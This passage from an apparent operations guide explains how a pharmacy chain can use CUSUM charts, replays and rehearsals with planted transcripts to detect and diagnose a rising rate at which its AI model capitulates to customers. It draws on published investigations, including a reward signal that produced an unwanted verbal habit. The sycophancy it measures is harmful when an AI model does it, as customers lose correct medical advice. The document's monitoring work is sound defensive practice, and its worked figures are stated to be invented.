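The last time the CUSUM was at zero is an estimate of when the change began. In an illustrative example, the monitoring system updates the CUSUM once a day after grading 100 conversations. The threshold is 8, and the CUSUM was last at zero on 2 June.

| Date | Capitulations | Day's evidence | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June | 17 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 4 June | 19 | −0.7 | 0 |
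| 5 June | 24 | +1.1 | 1.1 |
| 6 June | 16 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 7 June | 25 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 June | 23 | +0.8 | 2.3 |
| 9 June | 27 | +2.2 | 4.5 |
| 10 June | 22 | +0.4 | 4.9 |
| 11 June | 27 | +2.2 | 7.1 |
| 12 June | 26 | +1.9 | 9.0 |

The total was last at zero at the end of 6 June, so the best estimate is that the change began on 7 June. Staff can check how certain this is by adding up the daily evidence from other possible starting dates. The sum is 9.0 from 7 June and 8.3 from 5 June, so the data are only about twice as likely if the change began on 7 June as if it began on 5 June. A rough rule is to keep every date whose sum is within 2 of the largest, which here leaves 4 to 8 June. If the rise were half as large, each conversation would provide about a quarter of the evidence, and the range would be about four times as wide.

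The estimate can be badly wrong if the rate rises slowly. In the earlier example, where the rate rises by 0.05 percentage points a day, the total doesn't start to climb steadily until about 58 days after the rise begins, so staff would look for the cause in the wrong month.

The next step is to compare the date range with the release log, which should include changes to the model, settings and grader, as well as events such as advertising campaigns. Each entry should give the start and end of the rollout and the share of traffic affected. A change that reached customers only after the range is unlikely to be the cause, but a change inside the range may be there by chance. If the log gains an entry every three days on average, a random five-day range has about an 80% chance of containing at least one.

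An older fault can also become visible when something else changes. McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that from 5 August 2025, Anthropic's systems sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers made the problem much worse. It peaked at 16% of requests in one hour on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

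If misrouting had doubled the capitulation rate in misrouted traffic from 18% to 36%, the overall rate would have risen by only 0.14 percentage points at first and 2.9 at the peak. A chart would probably have dated the change to late August, more than three weeks after the original fault.

### Why earlier investigations were slow

AI companies have described several investigations into other kinds of decline in their assistants, and user reports played a large part in starting them. Anthropic's misrouting fault overlapped with two other bugs introduced in late August. On 12 September, 38 days after the first bug appeared, Anthropic announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes.

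McAllister gives several reasons for the delay. The evaluations were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, and Anthropic had no clear way to connect a jump in complaints on 29 August with that day's server change. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their later requests also tended to go there. The pharmacy chain should record the server or route for each graded conversation, if its provider makes this available, so that staff can compare grades across servers or routes.

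In spring 2026, the bug that discarded Claude's earlier reasoning got past code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. An unrelated internal experiment made it harder to reproduce, and a change in how the product displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It has since promised that more staff will use the exact version of the product that customers use.

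*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated user complaints about its coding assistant, Codex. Neither the team's own use nor its main product measures had shown an obvious problem. OpenAI moved all its staff to the set-up customers used, and the team removed more than 60 switches for optional features. A small group then spent a week testing possible causes one by one and found no single large cause. They ruled out recent prompt changes and web search, but found slightly worse performance on some older hardware and a bug that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The user mix had also changed, with users connecting more external tools.

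That search apparently missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch traced another fault to a release on 1 October 2025 and reported its cause on 8 January 2026, more than two months after the team published its findings. According to Fitch, the fault appeared only in release builds and certain computer environments, and it produced no obvious error message. Staff should therefore record how large an effect each check could have detected and which set-ups it covered.

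The case most like slowly growing deference is a harmless verbal habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, which did not seem alarming at the time. After a larger rise with GPT-5.4, the company compared groups of users and found that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

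OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal used to train that personality. The habit had also spread to responses generated without the personality, so a problem concentrated in one segment may also exist in others. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and the company had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress the habit.

### Choosing a response

| Response | Evidence needed | How easily the chain can undo it |
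|---|---|---|
| Grade more conversations | An alarm, even without an explanation | Immediately |
| Patch the system prompt | New data confirm the rise, and the patch works in replays | Within minutes |
| Restore an old setting or model | A comparison on the same conversations links the rise to the change | Usually within a day, if both versions remain available |
| Ask the provider to retrain the model | The problem persists across settings and comes from training | Slowly, and only with the provider's help |
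| Notify customers | People have confirmed that the assistant gave harmful advice | A notice cannot be withdrawn, only corrected |

A reversible step should require less evidence when the harm is more serious. Anthropic undid a server change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution even though it couldn't reproduce the suspected bug. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI patched the system prompt before it completed the slower rollback.

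The chain can notify customers before it finds the cause. A customer whom the assistant wrongly told to combine two painkillers needs a correction whether the cause was memory or new weights. The chain should also tell customers about changes it expects to be minor. OpenAI did not proactively announce the GPT-4o update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and later promised to describe known limitations when announcing such updates.

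Before release, a fix has to be tested to check that the assistant still corrects itself when the user is right. With 100 correction probes on each version, a fall in the correction rate from 80% to 70% would not be statistically significant, so a small test could pass a fix that makes the assistant stubborn. With 1,000 probes on each, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 percentage points, and the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a five-point fall.

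### One alarm from start to finish

The figures in this example are invented. On 24 June, the unadjusted chart of live traffic raises an alarm. Its total was last zero on 10 June, and since then the grader has found 315 capitulations in 1,400 conversations, a rate of 22.5% compared with the usual 18%.

The grader gives the frozen transcripts the same labels as before, and people agree with its labels on a new sample. The rate on the fixed probes is 10.2%, compared with a baseline of 10%. Allowing for daily variation, this rules out a rise of more than about 1.7 points on those probes.

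The log has two entries near the estimated date. On 9 June the chain began advertising its assistant as a wellness coach, and on 11 June a new version of the app began placing up to 20 stored notes about the customer before each conversation, instead of five. Since then, wellbeing questions have grown from a fifth to two fifths of disputes.

| Topic | Conversations | Capitulations expected at the old rates | Actual capitulations |
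|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 840 | 126 | 138 |
| Wellbeing | 560 | 168 | 177 |
| Total | 1,400 | 294 | 315 |

At a rate of 18%, we would expect 252 capitulations in the chain. The new mix accounts for 42 of the 63 capitulations above that number. The remaining 21 amount to a rise of 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 3.6. This estimate may be too high because the calculation starts at the last zero, the date that makes the evidence for a rise look strongest.

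Staff can conclude that the change in topics explains most of the rise, and that about 22 more customers a day are losing a correct answer. The assistant may still have changed, because the probes use fresh accounts without memory and would miss any effect of the extra notes. But staff can't yet attribute the remaining rise to the notes, because it could be due to chance or a shift towards harder questions within each topic.

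They first grade all 500 disputes a day for another week. Given the mix, they expect 735 capitulations in the 3,500 new conversations and find 790, an excess of 2.3 standard errors. They then replay 700 conversations twice, once with five notes and once with 20. In 37 conversations the assistant gives in only when it has 20 notes, and in 18 only when it has five. The capitulation rate is 2.7 percentage points higher with 20 notes, with a standard error of 1.1, so the extra notes probably explain much of the remaining rise.

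Going back to five notes would lower capitulation but fails the correction check. In this check, run on test accounts, a scripted customer objects because of a medical condition recorded in the notes. The assistant makes the warranted correction in 82% of 1,000 probes with 20 notes but only 75% with five, because the shorter list sometimes omits the condition. The chain instead keeps 20 notes but leaves out customers' opinions about medicines. Capitulation in the replays then falls to the level seen with five notes, and the correction rate is 81%. The chain releases this version and starts separate work on the wellbeing answers, because the new mix alone would still keep capitulation at about 21%.

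### Restarting the chart

After a fix, staff should reset the CUSUM to zero and keep the old baseline. They can do the same if they find no cause. If the rate really is 24%, the chart will raise another alarm after about 620 conversations on average. The average run length before a false alarm is 282,500 conversations, so the chance of one within 620 conversations is only about 0.2%. A quick second alarm is therefore strong evidence of a real rise.

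If grading errors caused the alarm, staff should correct the affected labels and recalculate the total. Setting it to zero instead could discard evidence of a real change that happened at the same time.

A new baseline is appropriate after a change to the questions or the grader, or after a model change that the chain has knowingly accepted. The chain should not reset the baseline just to stop the alarms, because small rises would then add up unnoticed, as they can when every release resets it.

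In the worked example, the adjusted chart can keep its expected rate for each topic. At 21%, the unadjusted chart would still raise an alarm about every four weeks. Staff can silence these repeat alarms until an agreed date while someone improves the wellbeing answers, but the absolute limits should stay in force.

### Rehearsing with known capitulations

The earlier test with an agreeable system prompt measures how well the grader and chart detect a known change, while a rehearsal also tests the people who respond to an alarm. One organiser secretly replaces seven of the 100 conversations graded each day with transcripts that people have already labelled as capitulations. This raises the rate from 18% to about 24%. If the grader catches only 80% of capitulations, the organiser needs about ten transcripts a day for the same rise.

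The chart should raise an alarm after about six days on average. The organiser records how long the alarm takes, when someone responds, whether the estimated change date is right and how quickly staff find the inserted transcripts. Staff should find the transcripts during the pipeline check, because they match no real customer account. In a second rehearsal, the organiser can stop the grader for a day to see whether anyone notices the missing data.

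During a rehearsal, the organiser keeps a private chart of the real conversations so that a genuine rise in deference doesn't go unnoticed. The organiser also stops staff before they change the live product. Afterwards, the organiser removes the inserted transcripts and recalculates the main chart.

Between rehearsals, a smaller daily test can show whether the grader is still working. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends regularly feeding known violations to a monitor. The chain could send its grader five known capitulations a day and leave them out of the charted rate. A grader that normally catches 80% would miss all five only about once in 3,000 days, so staff should investigate the first time it happens.
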